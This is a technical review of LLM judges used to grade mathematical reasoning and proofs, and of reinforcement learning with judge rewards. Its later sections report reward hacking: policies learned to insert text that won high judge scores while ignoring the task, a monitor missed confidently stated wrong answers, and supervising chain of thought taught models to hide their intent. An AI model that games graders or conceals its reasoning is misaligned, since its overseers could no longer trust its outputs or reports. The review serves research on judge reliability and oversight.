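A developer can select the best of several attempts at a proof by scoring each one or by comparing them in a pairwise tournament. One earlier study found the tournament better, while Ma and colleagues found scoring on a seven-point scale better. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) revisits this disagreement using two open judges, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, on two sets of proofs. Which format worked better depended on the dataset and the judge.

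The two methods used different numbers of judge calls, however. The pointwise judge graded each proof 32 times and the researchers averaged the grades, while the tournament compared every pair. For eight proofs, that makes 256 grades against 28 comparisons, and the numbers become equal only at 65 proofs. For small groups, comparison therefore did about as well as scoring with far fewer calls. Scoring might not do as well with only one or two grades per proof.

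*ProofJudge* (2026) examines how LLM judges rate the quality of proofs whose validity is largely settled. The proofs come from Mathlib, a library for the proof-checking language Lean. A program checks every step, but human reviewers still send work back for revision. Each judge scored the version before revision and the accepted version separately, with no indication that the other existed. In 218 pairs, two open-weight judges gave the accepted version the higher score 70.2% and 69.3% of the time, with margins of error of 7 to 9 percentage points.

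This is close to the case where both answers are right and only the reasoning differs, and it shows that scores given separately partly reflect the reviewers' preferences. *ProofJudge* didn't test whether the same judges would do better if they saw both versions together. Reviewers' objections to formal proofs also tend to be about economy and style, which have little to do with cancelling the sixes.

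### Small checks on judges used in research

Many papers that rely on a judge include a brief human check. Zimmer and colleagues compared students trained with plain GRPO to students trained with limits on how far they could stray from a teacher. One annotator reviewed 60 of their judge's verdicts without knowing which training method had produced each solution, and agreed with all 60. This result is still compatible with a true error rate of about 5%.

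The 60 verdicts in this check come from the audit of single solutions, although Zimmer and colleagues cite it in support of their pairwise judge. The published win rates therefore have no human validation. The annotator was also reviewing the judge's verdicts, and someone who reads "no error" before looking for one is more likely to agree. In pilot runs, the judge sometimes flagged valid but unusual shortcuts as errors and missed small arithmetic slips.

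The same judge can agree with human raters far more on some questions than on others. In *BIASTRACE*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) labelled reasoning traces on questions about social stereotypes. Two team members annotated about 100 traces, and DeepSeek-V3.2 applied the same labels.

| Label | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Uses outside knowledge about a demographic group | 0.84 |
| Makes an assumption about a group | 0.65 |
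| Overthinks | 0.64 |
| Reflects on the purpose of the question | 0.64 |
| Acknowledges possible bias | 0.46 |
| Uses outside knowledge about the topic | 0.30 |
| Missing logic | 0.18 |
| Unresolved | 0.07 |

Ramineni and colleagues dropped the last two labels, which was sensible for their purposes, but missing logic is the label closest to this report's subject. The judge matched the human verdict on it for only 49% of traces. The VAIR graders also did worst on missing steps. People may find this label difficult too. The two annotators measured their agreement on 12 pilot traces, but the label never applied in any of them, so there is no meaningful figure for human agreement to compare with the judge's.

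An overall score can hide such differences. *MM-OPERA* (Huang, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on finding links between remote concepts, uses a judge to rate each step for reasonableness, distinctiveness and knowledge. The formula for the reasoning score multiplies the first two ratings and adds a weighted share of the third. A mistake in any one rating changes the score, so a developer needs to know how well the judge agrees with human raters on each.

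### Agreement with another model

Some figures presented as validation compare models only with other models. In the study by Pathak and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's ratings were within one point of GPT-4o's in 82% of cases and of Claude Sonnet 4.5's in 75%, but exact matches occurred in only 50% and 41%. The highest of the study's three agreement rates was with GPT-4o, a larger model from the same company, as would be expected if the two models rate similarly. Likewise, Lin and colleagues tested HIPPO's judges against labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

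*TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) uses a small classifier to label each sentence of a trace as a claim, evidence, a qualification and so on, then computes a score from the sequence of labels. On mathematics prompts, this score agreed with an LLM judge 64% of the time. Three researchers labelled 400 sentences to check the classifier, but nobody checked whether the final score matched human judgments of the reasoning. Kim and Yang describe the classifier's F1 score of 0.666 as close to the human ceiling, a kappa of 0.672, but F1 and kappa are on different scales, so the similar values don't show that the classifier is near that ceiling.

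### The figures side by side

| Study | What was graded | Raters | Format | Measure | Result | Split by answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | 224 students' answers | Experts | Scores | Same mark | 26–38%; second person 82% | No |
| Mao and colleagues | 224 model-written solutions | Experts | Scores | Same mark | 37–68% | No |
| Pathak and colleagues | 500 traces | Ten annotators, one per trace | Scores | Within one point; rank correlation | 78%; 0.73 | No |
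| Pathak and colleagues | 500 traces | GPT-4o, not people | Scores | Within one point | 82% | No |
| *The Open Proof Corpus* | 292 proofs | Human graders | Pass or fail | Agreement | 89.3%; two people 90.4% on other proofs | Mostly no short answer |
| *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* | Average grades of 14 models | Experts | Scores | Correlation | 0.96 and 0.93 | Mostly no short answer |
| *ProofJudge* | 218 pairs of formal proofs | Library reviewers | Separate scores, turned into preferences | Same preference | 70.2% and 69.3% for two judges | No short answer |
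| Zimmer and colleagues | 60 verdicts | One annotator | Pass or fail | Agreement | 100% | No |
| Ramineni and colleagues | About 100 traces | Two team members | Labels | Kappa | 0.07–0.84 | No |
| Kim and Yang | Answers to mathematics prompts | An LLM judge, not people | Score from a classifier | Agreement | 64% | No |

None of the studies in the table that use tasks with a checkable answer break down their results to show whether the judge assessed the steps or only checked the final answer. This problem is smallest in the proof studies, where the best judges come close to human graders on pass/fail verdicts. Those results are the strongest evidence that a judge can assess an argument, but they come from strong judges reading complete proofs. A small judge reading a policy's rough working may do much worse.

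None of these studies tested both pairwise and pointwise judging against people's choices between two reasoning traces. The human evidence for preferring pairwise judging comes from chat responses, as on MT-Bench, where raters assessed overall quality. The closest evidence for reasoning is the proof-selection experiment, which found that neither format was consistently better.

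## Training experiments: gains from judge rewards

Researchers can also test a judge by using its verdicts as a reward and measuring what the policy learns. In one study, adding a pairwise judge to verifiable rewards raised a model's average accuracy by four points. Another team tried this method on problems whose answers the model had already seen, and the method did worse than verifiable rewards alone. The system with the best results on hard mathematics learned from a pointwise grader.

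### A win rate added to the answer check

Sutawika and colleagues built SP3F (Self-Play with Privileged Pairwise Feedback) to teach Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, to reason in 18 languages. The model first imitates English solutions translated into those languages. In the reinforcement learning stage, it writes eight responses to each translated mathematics problem, and each response earns

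$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{language}} + w$$

The first three terms are each 1 or 0 and reward a correct answer, an answer in the required box, and a response with more than 70% of its text in the target language. The last term, $w$, is the response's win rate against the other seven responses, as judged by GPT-4o-mini using an English solution as a guide. A correct answer therefore adds as much to the reward as winning all seven comparisons instead of losing them all.

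| Benchmark | Verifiable rewards alone | With the judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (MGSM) | 65.34% | 72.50% | +7.16 |
| Harder mathematics (MT Math100) | 44.50% | 56.84% | +12.34 |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 68.18% | 67.54% | −0.64 |
| General knowledge (Global MMLU Lite) | 53.15% | 50.76% | −2.39 |
| Average | 57.79% | 61.91% | +4.12 |

All the training problems were mathematical, and all the gains were in mathematics. They were largest in languages where the model started out weakest. On MGSM, accuracy in Telugu rose from 14.3% to 34.1%, but in English only from 91.0% to 93.1%. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 0.6% of the Telugu problems. At that rate, about 95% of groups of eight responses contain no right answer, so the answer check gives all eight the same score, but the judge can still rank them.

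Some of the gain on MT Math100 may come from the model switching languages. Telugu accuracy rose from 12.6% to 35.9%, while the share of responses written mainly in Telugu fell from 97.2% to 68.2%. A judge that scores responses on their closeness to an English solution might encourage the switch. But switching can't be the whole explanation, because the MGSM responses stayed in Telugu and accuracy on the English version of MT Math100 also rose by six points.

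Sutawika and colleagues also trained one model with a judge that saw the English solution and another with a judge that didn't. The models averaged 64.6% and 63.5%, respectively. The first figure should match the 61.91% in the main results, but it is 2.7 points higher, and the paper doesn't explain why. This discrepancy is larger than the 1.1-point difference between the two models. On MT Math100, the first model scored 56.8% in both sets of results. The model trained without the reference scored 53.6%, so about three-quarters of the gain over verifiable rewards came from pairwise judging without a reference. SP3F wasn't compared with a pointwise judge, so these results don't show whether scoring each response separately would have worked as well.

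### Problems whose answers the model has seen

HIPPO, the method from Lin and colleagues that compares traces with hinted ones, targets a different situation, in which the model has already seen the answers to its training problems. They collected about 5,000 problems each in mathematics and medicine, leaving out those the base model solved more than half the time. To simulate prior exposure, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the final answers, including worked reasoning for 20% of the data so that the model wouldn't stop reasoning altogether. They then used the same problems for reinforcement learning.

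HIPPO gave a binary bonus to each trace that reached the right answer and won more than half of its comparisons with hinted traces. The table shows average accuracy over five test sets for the models trained on mathematics and over six for those trained on medicine.

| Reward | Trained on mathematics | Trained on medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Answer check | 54.0% | 53.0% |
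| With a pointwise reward | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| With win rates within the group (Pref-GRPO) | 53.4% | 49.9% |
| With SP3F's method | 52.5% | 52.4% |
| HIPPO | 55.5% | 55.4% |

HIPPO was the only judge reward that beat the answer check, by 1.5 and 2.4 points. Most of the medical gain came from two sets of biology questions. On the genetics set, HIPPO scored 32.8% and the answer check 25.0%. Those scores are consistent with 16 questions and four responses to each, so the difference would be five responses out of 64. The average gain on the other four medical sets was about half a point. The mathematics-trained model improved on all five of its test sets, by 0.6 to 3.4 points. However, Lin and colleagues report no repeated training runs, which would show how much scores vary by chance.

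HIPPO attributes the pointwise reward's poor results to small judges, which graded single traces at close to chance in its tests. Two of the three judges did perform that poorly, but Qwen3 4B did not, and HIPPO's own judge is a 4B model. If the pointwise reward used the same judge, weak grading is a poor explanation for its five-point loss in medicine.

Lin and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the reasoning behind right answers on the medical training problems. Gemini judged the reasoning worse after training with the answer check alone than after fine-tuning, and judged HIPPO's the best of the methods compared. In one example, the problem is to choose a medium for culturing the bacterium behind a child's cough. The model trained on the answer check alone names *Pseudomonas* but still picks the right medium. HIPPO's model correctly identifies whooping cough, but its trace calls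 pertussis toxin "pertactin", a different protein, so it is not the faithful derivation that the paper describes.

A further measurement suggests why the answer check did harm. Lin and colleagues calculated how improbable the model's own text is, according to the model, when the reasoning comes before the answer and when the answer comes first. A large gap means that the model gives much higher probability to the usual order, with reasoning first. During training with the answer check, the gap fell from 6.08 to 0.93 on problems the model had seen, but only from 6.92 to 4.28 on MATH-500. So on familiar problems, reasoning became almost as probable after the answer as before it. The published figures don't include HIPPO's model, so they don't show whether its reward prevents this.

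### Why SP3F's reward helped in one study and not the other

In the mathematics experiment, SP3F's method scored 4.6 points below the answer check on CARP-EN and 4.2 points below it on TheoremQA. On the other three test sets, it was within a point of the answer check. Several differences between the studies could explain the shortfall, but no experiment isolates their effects.

One difference is the policy's starting point. SP3F's judge was most useful where the model could solve hardly any problems. Lin and colleagues trained on English problems with a model that already averaged 50.8%. More of its answers therefore earned a reward from the answer check, and the judge needed less guidance than it would in Telugu or Swahili.

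SP3F also rewards every response for its win rate, including those with wrong answers. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, responses with right answers tend to win, so the win rate partly measures correctness, which the answer check already covers. HIPPO avoids this by comparing only traces with right answers.

Using raw win rates as the reward may matter too. On medical questions similar to the training data, HIPPO reached 61.7% with its pass-or-fail reward but 58.3% when Lin and colleagues used the raw win rate instead. The answer check alone had reached 61.2%. Suppose four traces all have right answers and beat their hinted opponents 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. With raw win rates, GRPO gives them advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training discourages the last two traces even though they usually beat their opponents. With the pass-or-fail reward, all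 four pass, so their advantages are zero.

Sutawika and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't magnify small gaps in this way. Lin and colleagues list ordinary GRPO in their settings. If they ran SP3F's reward with it, they tested a less favorable version of the method. They also don't specify which judge replaced GPT-4o-mini.

### Comparing with a teacher

In *Teach-to-Reason*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested pairwise and pointwise rewards on questions about chest X-rays. The policies, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, receive the image and the question. A teacher model also receives the correct answer and the radiologist's report, and writes ten reference traces as opponents for the policy's traces. The judge, a 4B Qwen model, also receives the answer and the report, and must choose a winner in each comparison. The teacher trains in rounds against an earlier copy of itself, so the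 opponents improve along with the policy.

If the answer check gives traces in a group different rewards, the policy's share of wins only changes the ranking within the better-scoring traces and within the worse-scoring ones, and can't turn a negative advantage positive. If the answer check gives every trace the same reward, the share of wins alone determines the advantages. In the simpler pointwise method, the judge states once whether a trace is acceptable, and a "yes" adds 1 to the reward.

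These are averages over the six test sets, calculated from the published scores:

| Reward | 2B policy | 4B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.0% | 34.7% |
| Answer check | 25.8% | 34.4% |
| With a pointwise verdict | 30.0% | 34.8% |
| With comparisons, fixed teacher | 33.2% | 37.2% |
| With comparisons, improving teacher (final round) | 37.9% | 39.9% |

Comparison with the improving teacher beat the pointwise verdict by 8 points for the smaller policy and 5 for the larger. Some of this gain comes from two differences other than format: the pairwise score averages ten verdicts instead of one, and it enters the reward in a more complex way. To check the second difference, Han, Liu and colleagues added the share of wins to the 2B policy's reward in the same way as the pointwise verdict. The policy then averaged 34.3%, still four points above the pointwise result.

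Nearly all the benefit came from groups in which the answer check gave every trace the same reward. The 2B policy averaged 37.1% when comparisons were used only in those groups and 27.6% when they were used only in the other groups. This fits the additive model, but the answer check gives the policy no training signal in those groups, so a good pointwise score might also have helped there. Han, Liu and colleagues didn't test a pointwise score in those groups alone.

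They also confirmed that an opponent can be too strong. The 2B policy averaged over 33% when its fixed opponent was the original teacher or the first-round teacher. When the opponent was the second-round or third-round teacher, the policy almost never won a comparison and averaged 27%.

The size of the gains is less certain than their direction. The 4B policy averaged 37.3%, 42.5% and 39.9% after successive rounds, so the choice of round matters as much as the choice of reward. The baseline was also weak, since training on the answer check left the 2B policy worse than the untrained model. This may be because about 80% of the training questions were multiple choice, while all the test questions were open-ended.

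The team evaluated the traces by training a new 2B model on 20,000 traces from each method, rather than having anyone rate them directly. The model trained on pairwise traces averaged 34.6%, compared with 29.7% for the one trained on pointwise traces. But the traces included their final answers, right or wrong, so the higher average may reflect better answers rather than better reasoning.

### Training a grader for the job

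The judges in the experiments above were mostly general-purpose models with a prompt. For TraceLift, Han, Shi and colleagues trained a separate reward model on 6,000 problems, each with one sound trace and several flawed variants. It scores one trace at a time, but its training also includes the term

$$-\log \sigma(s^{+} - s^{-})$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $s^{+}$ and $s^{-}$ are its scores for a sound and a flawed trace to the same problem. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again. The model learns partly from comparisons and then works pointwise, which avoids the cost of comparing traces during reinforcement learning. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, found that adding such contrasts raised a small judge's average F1 score from 87.9 to 90.4, though they didn't use it to train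 a policy.

TraceLift multiplies this quality score by the uplift, which is how much the planner's reasoning raises the executor's success rate. The table gives results on code problems with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Test results only | 52.28% |
| Test results, plus trained score times uplift (TraceLift) | 54.89% |
| Test results, plus prompted judge's score times uplift | 51.54% |
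| Test results, plus trained score without uplift | 51.55% |
| Trained score times uplift, without test results | 52.69% |

The prompted judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, used the same rubric but gave almost every trace full marks, so it could hardly have helped. The fourth row is more surprising, because adding the trained score directly to the reward didn't help either, even though that score clearly distinguishes sound traces from flawed ones. The gain appeared only when the developers also measured whether the reasoning was useful to the executor.

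TraceLift outperformed training on test results alone for all three of its base models, by 2.0 to 2.6 points on code and 0.8 to 4.5 on mathematics. Longer traces don't explain the gains. Toward the end of training, the Qwen2.5-7B planner's traces averaged 136 tokens with TraceLift, compared with 166 when it was trained on test results alone.

The gains may be no larger than the variation between training runs. When Han, Shi and colleagues estimated uplift from five executor attempts instead of three, the score fell from 54.89% to 53.18%, although more attempts should give a better estimate. They suggest that averaging blurs useful differences, but chance is just as plausible. They describe the main results as averages over three seeds, but every code score corresponds to a whole number of solved problems, such as 119 of 164 on one benchmark. Averages of three different runs would almost never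 all do so. The evaluation always picks the most likely next token, so repeating it on the same trained model with a new seed would give the same score. That would explain the whole numbers, so the three seeds were probably not three training runs.

The instructions for writing the flawed mathematics traces require the reasoning to imply a wrong final answer. The reward model was therefore trained on few if any traces that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, although the paper's stated aim is to stop rewarding such traces.

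### Proof graders trained on human grades

The strongest case for pointwise rewards comes from proofs, where there is often no short answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) started with 17,503 competition problems and had mathematicians grade a sample of model-written proofs. A complete proof got 1, a sound proof with minor gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. They trained a grader model to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's.

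A grader can earn that reward by predicting the right score and inventing faults to justify it. To prevent this, mathematicians also rated the grader's criticisms, and the team trained a second grader to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. Multiplying the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating raised the average quality of the criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96, without changing how accurately the first grader predicted scores. The second grader both helped determine the reward and produced these quality figures, so the figures may overstate the improvement.

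The policy then learned to write proofs and to grade its own work. Its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is the grader's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the policy gives itself, and $m$ is the quality of its self-criticism. There is also a format check. If $m$ is 1, the possible rewards include:

| Grader's score | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
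| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a fault always pays better than hiding it, and fixing the fault pays better still.

As the proofs improved, their faults became harder for people to find. The team therefore ran the grader on each new proof many times and used the second check to vet every reported fault. A proof got the lowest reported score if the check confirmed enough of the analyses supporting that score, and full marks if it confirmed no reported fault. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels replaced human grading entirely. Shao and colleagues state that the labels agreed well with expert judgment but give no figure.

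In competition results assessed by mathematicians, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam undergraduate competition, where the best human score was 90. These results reflect both training and a compute-intensive search. For each problem, the system began with 64 proofs, analyzed each one 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with single attempts at 91 easier problems, but DeepSeek scored those attempts with its own grader, which the model had been trained to score well on.

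In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used a cheaper version of this approach to train a 4B model on about 5,000 olympiad problems. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and GPT-OSS-20B used it to score proofs from 0 to 7. The model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, an olympiad proof benchmark, and 57% with a procedure that uses up to 2 million tokens per problem. The marking schemes replace a grader trained on human scores, but QED-Nano still benefits indirectly from those scores because it first learned from 7,500 proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2.

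Two other projects trained only the grader. *ProofVerifier* (2026) combined agreement among several models with human audits, which cut labeling effort more than 12-fold. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B to check a 35B grader's verdicts during training, much like DeepSeek's second grader.

### Comparing the designs

| System | Largest policy | Pairwise and pointwise rewards compared? | Repeated training runs | Who or what assessed the reasoning |
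|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP3F | 7B | No | None reported | GPT-4o-mini, also the training judge |
| HIPPO | 7B | Yes | None reported | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| TraceLift | 8B | No | Three seeds, probably not separate training runs | The executor's success rate |
| Teach-to-Reason | 4B | Yes | None reported | Accuracy of a new model trained on the traces |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 685B | No | None reported | Mathematicians |

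DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that a pointwise grader can help train a model to a very high level when experts supply the initial grades and a second model checks the grader's criticisms. It doesn't show that the pointwise format is better than the pairwise one, because the model is about a hundred times the size of the policies in the pairwise experiments.

Both direct comparisons favor pairwise judging, but neither included a pointwise judge of that kind. Teach-to-Reason compared a reward based on ten pairwise comparisons with one based on a single yes-or-no verdict from a prompted judge. HIPPO's pairwise score averages 16 verdicts, and Lin and colleagues describe the pointwise alternative only as a standard reward model. A fairer test would train a pointwise grader on expert scores, average as many grades per trace as the pairwise judge makes comparisons, and train the same policy separately with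 each reward over several runs.

Such a test would also need people to read the traces, because accuracy can rise even if the judge hasn't detected any bad reasoning. In SP3F and Teach-to-Reason, much of the gain may have come from ranking responses that the answer check couldn't separate. Replacing the judge in those same groups with a crude score, such as the model's confidence in its own text, would test this. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain didn't depend on the judge's assessment of the reasoning. None of the five studies ran this control.

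## Training experiments: how judge rewards fail

A policy's reward can rise throughout training while its responses get worse. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on general instructions with no answer key, so the judge supplied the whole reward. They observed this failure with judges that had agreed closely with a much stronger model before training began. Some of their other judges failed in a way that was harder to detect, because the stronger model's ratings rose too.

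### Reward over-optimization

The design comes from an older OpenAI study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human ratings are expensive, the study used a large reward model (a model trained to score responses) in place of human raters. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels, and a policy then trained on a proxy's scores. The proxy's score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

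The same thing happened without any training, when the policy wrote $n$ responses and the proxy picked the best one ("best-of-$n$"). Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved from the original policy by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

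Here $\alpha$ reflects the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. It returns to zero at 4 times the peak's divergence for best-of-$n$ and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

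Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow bell curves. Then the share of any gain in the proxy's score that is real is, on average,

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and noise have equal variance, half the gain in proxy score reflects better quality. The gold score then rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. It would fall only if something else happened, such as the policy learning to produce a kind of response that the proxy systematically overrates.

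Larger proxy reward models and more labels raised the peak. A larger policy gained less from the reward but reached its peak at almost the same divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall occurs in methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model.

### Small judges taught by a large one

Liu and colleagues replaced the gold reward model with a gold judge, the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, which rated responses from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 examples to predict its ratings. Some of these models gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Those that reasoned first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then trained with GRPO on a reward that decreased as the squared error of their score increased.

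Three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters each were trained on these judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, the gold judge rated the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out instructions.

With judges that didn't reason, most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the gold judge's ratings collapsed. A larger judge delayed the collapse and let those ratings peak higher, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent it.

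Training with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem. The gold judge's ratings of the policies rose slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps, then much faster. In Gao and colleagues' design, this rise would count as success, because the gold model defines what a good response is.

Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 responses from one of these policies, an 8B Llama model trained with the 4B judge. The responses didn't do what the user had asked, but they consistently followed the same pattern of including text that led a judge to rate them as appropriate. The judges' prompt already included a rule to mark down any response crafted to win a high score. The researchers rewrote the prompt several times to target this pattern, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

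GPT-4.1 shared the gold judge's weakness. It is the judge in Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, where it compares a model's responses with a baseline model's. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The other two policies did less well on this benchmark, so training against a reasoning judge doesn't always produce an exploit that transfers this well.

### What agreement didn't predict

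Before training any policy, the team used Krippendorff's alpha to measure each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 ordinary responses. The table gives alpha multiplied by 100.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold judge's rating of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.72 | Collapsed |
| 8B, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 89.34 | Rose |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Collapsed |
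| 8B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 85.99 | Collapsed |
| 4B, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 85.94 | Rose |
| 4B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 85.10 | Collapsed |

The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge more closely than the 4B reasoning judge did, yet only the policies trained with the 4B reasoning judge kept the gold judge's approval. The two 4B judges differed by less than one point in agreement, but training with them had opposite results. Differences this small may be noise in a sample of 738, which would confirm that agreement scores couldn't be used to tell the judges apart.

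The test measured agreement on responses that nobody had optimized against the judge. Training moves the policy toward responses the judge overrates. If the test set contains no such responses, the judge's tendency to overrate them has no effect on alpha.

In both pairs, the result depended on whether the judge had been trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning is valuable. However, the responses suggest that a judge trained this way may also learn the gold judge's weaknesses, so that a policy exploiting one of them gets high scores from both. Policies trained against the GRPO-only judges also found exploits, but the gold judge didn't share those weaknesses and gave the responses low scores. If so, the collapsed ratings were the more useful result, because they made the problem visible.

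Longer reasoning had a similar effect. Liu and colleagues trained two more 8B judges to imitate the gold judge after limiting the length of its reasoning. Policies trained with the judge that wrote about 43 tokens per verdict showed severe reward hacking. Policies trained with the one that wrote about 200 did better, but were rated lower than those trained with the original judge, which wrote about 980.

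### Pairwise judges

The pairwise experiment used an 8B judge and rewarded each response with its win rate against the others in its group. The judge without reasoning matched the gold judge's choice in 90.0% of pairs, and the one with reasoning in 94.8%. As before, training with the non-reasoning judge led to a policy that the gold judge rated poorly, while training with the reasoning judge led to one that the gold judge rated highly for text that exploited it.

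On Arena-Hard-V2, this second policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, which include software and mathematics questions. OpenAI's o3 scored 86.8% on the hard prompts. For those prompts, the benchmark instructs GPT-4.1 to write its own answer before judging. Doing so had helped GPT-4 in Zheng and colleagues' test, but it didn't protect GPT-4.1 here.

The policy trained with the pointwise judge scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts. This may not mean that pairwise judging is easier to exploit, because the pairwise judge was twice as large and the benchmark is also pairwise, so only the policy trained with the pairwise judge was trained in the benchmark's format.

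Training with the pairwise judge took about six times as long, so Liu and colleagues ran no larger comparison. Win rates within a group always average one half, so the training reward can't show whether the policy is improving, standing still or exploiting the judge. The team had to compare the policy with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o, to follow its progress.

### From general instructions to reasoning traces

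A response that avoids the task would fail an answer check, so this exploit should work less well in mathematics. However, Mao and colleagues' exam answers and Pathak and colleagues' reasoning traces also came from writers that hadn't trained against the judge being tested, so a judge could match human raters on such text and still reward the wrong thing after a thousand training steps.

Some exploits are also specific to reasoning. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes tests of a system that monitors reinforcement learning for reward hacking. The system caught about 90% of the hacks, but it didn't reliably catch one in which a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it.

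Training can also change the text of a trace without changing how the model reaches its answer. For example, a policy that loses reward for simplifying 16/64 by cancelling the sixes could learn to divide both numbers by 16, or it could keep producing 1/4 from memory and learn to write the division before it. The two traces would look the same and earn the same reward, so a developer who reads traces to find out how the model works could not tell which had happened.

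Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text of a step reveals how much it mattered to the model that wrote it. They had small Qwen3 models solve problems from six mathematics benchmarks and split each trace into steps. At each step, the model finished the solution 50 times from that point, and the researchers counted how often it reached the original final answer. A step's importance is the change it makes:

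$$A_t = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{trace up to and including step } t) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{trace before step } t)$$

They called a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points in either direction. In the main test set, 1.8% of steps qualified. One trace contained two similar steps in which the model wrote that it might have made an error. The first had no effect, but the second led to a wrong sign in a point's coordinates and raised the chance of the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%.

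Language models then had to find the consequential steps from the text alone. The measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a model ranks the consequential steps near the top. A random ranking scores about 0.02. Even perfect judgment would score well below 1, because the importance estimates are noisy. The first row covers "critics", models that Du and colleagues trained for this task.

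| | Traces with wrong answers | Traces with right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained critics | 0.18–0.32 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Ceiling set by noise | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |

Without such training, the best judge reached only about a ninth of the ceiling on the main test set. The critics did much better on wrong answers, perhaps because the consequential step there is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot. Among the 0.5% of steps that the critics ranked highest in right answers, only 8% to 29% were consequential, depending on the critic and test set.

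The study shows that a reward for steps that look decisive would mostly go to steps that weren't decisive. It doesn't show that judges misjudge whether steps are sound, because importance in this sense is different from validity. A calculation can be essential to the argument and still score zero because the model would almost certainly have done it on any attempt. A score of zero also doesn't prove that reasoning had no effect, since the 50 continuations contain fresh reasoning.

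In another experiment, closer to reasoning written for show, the same team gave a Qwen3 model 100 questions about who was in the wrong in everyday conflicts, with and without a hint at the answer. Without the hint, 58% of traces contained at least one consequential step, compared with 15% with it. With the hint, the model still wrote out its reasoning, but most traces had no step that changed the answer it was heading toward, so a judge that rewarded them for rigor would be rewarding only the writing.

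Yu and colleagues found that rewarding right answers can also weaken the link between trace and answer, but a judge's reward affects traces in a different way. When the policy gets the right answer regardless of what it writes, the answer check gives every trace the same reward, so only the judge's reward shapes the text.

### Developers' policies on rewarding traces

For a related reason, leading developers try to keep graders from seeing traces. Their models write a private trace, often called a chain of thought, before the response that users see, and the developers want to monitor it for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI found that strong direct supervision of the trace can teach a model to hide its intent while continuing to misbehave. In December 2025, OpenAI described the trace as a private space where its reinforcement learning does not penalize the model's thinking.

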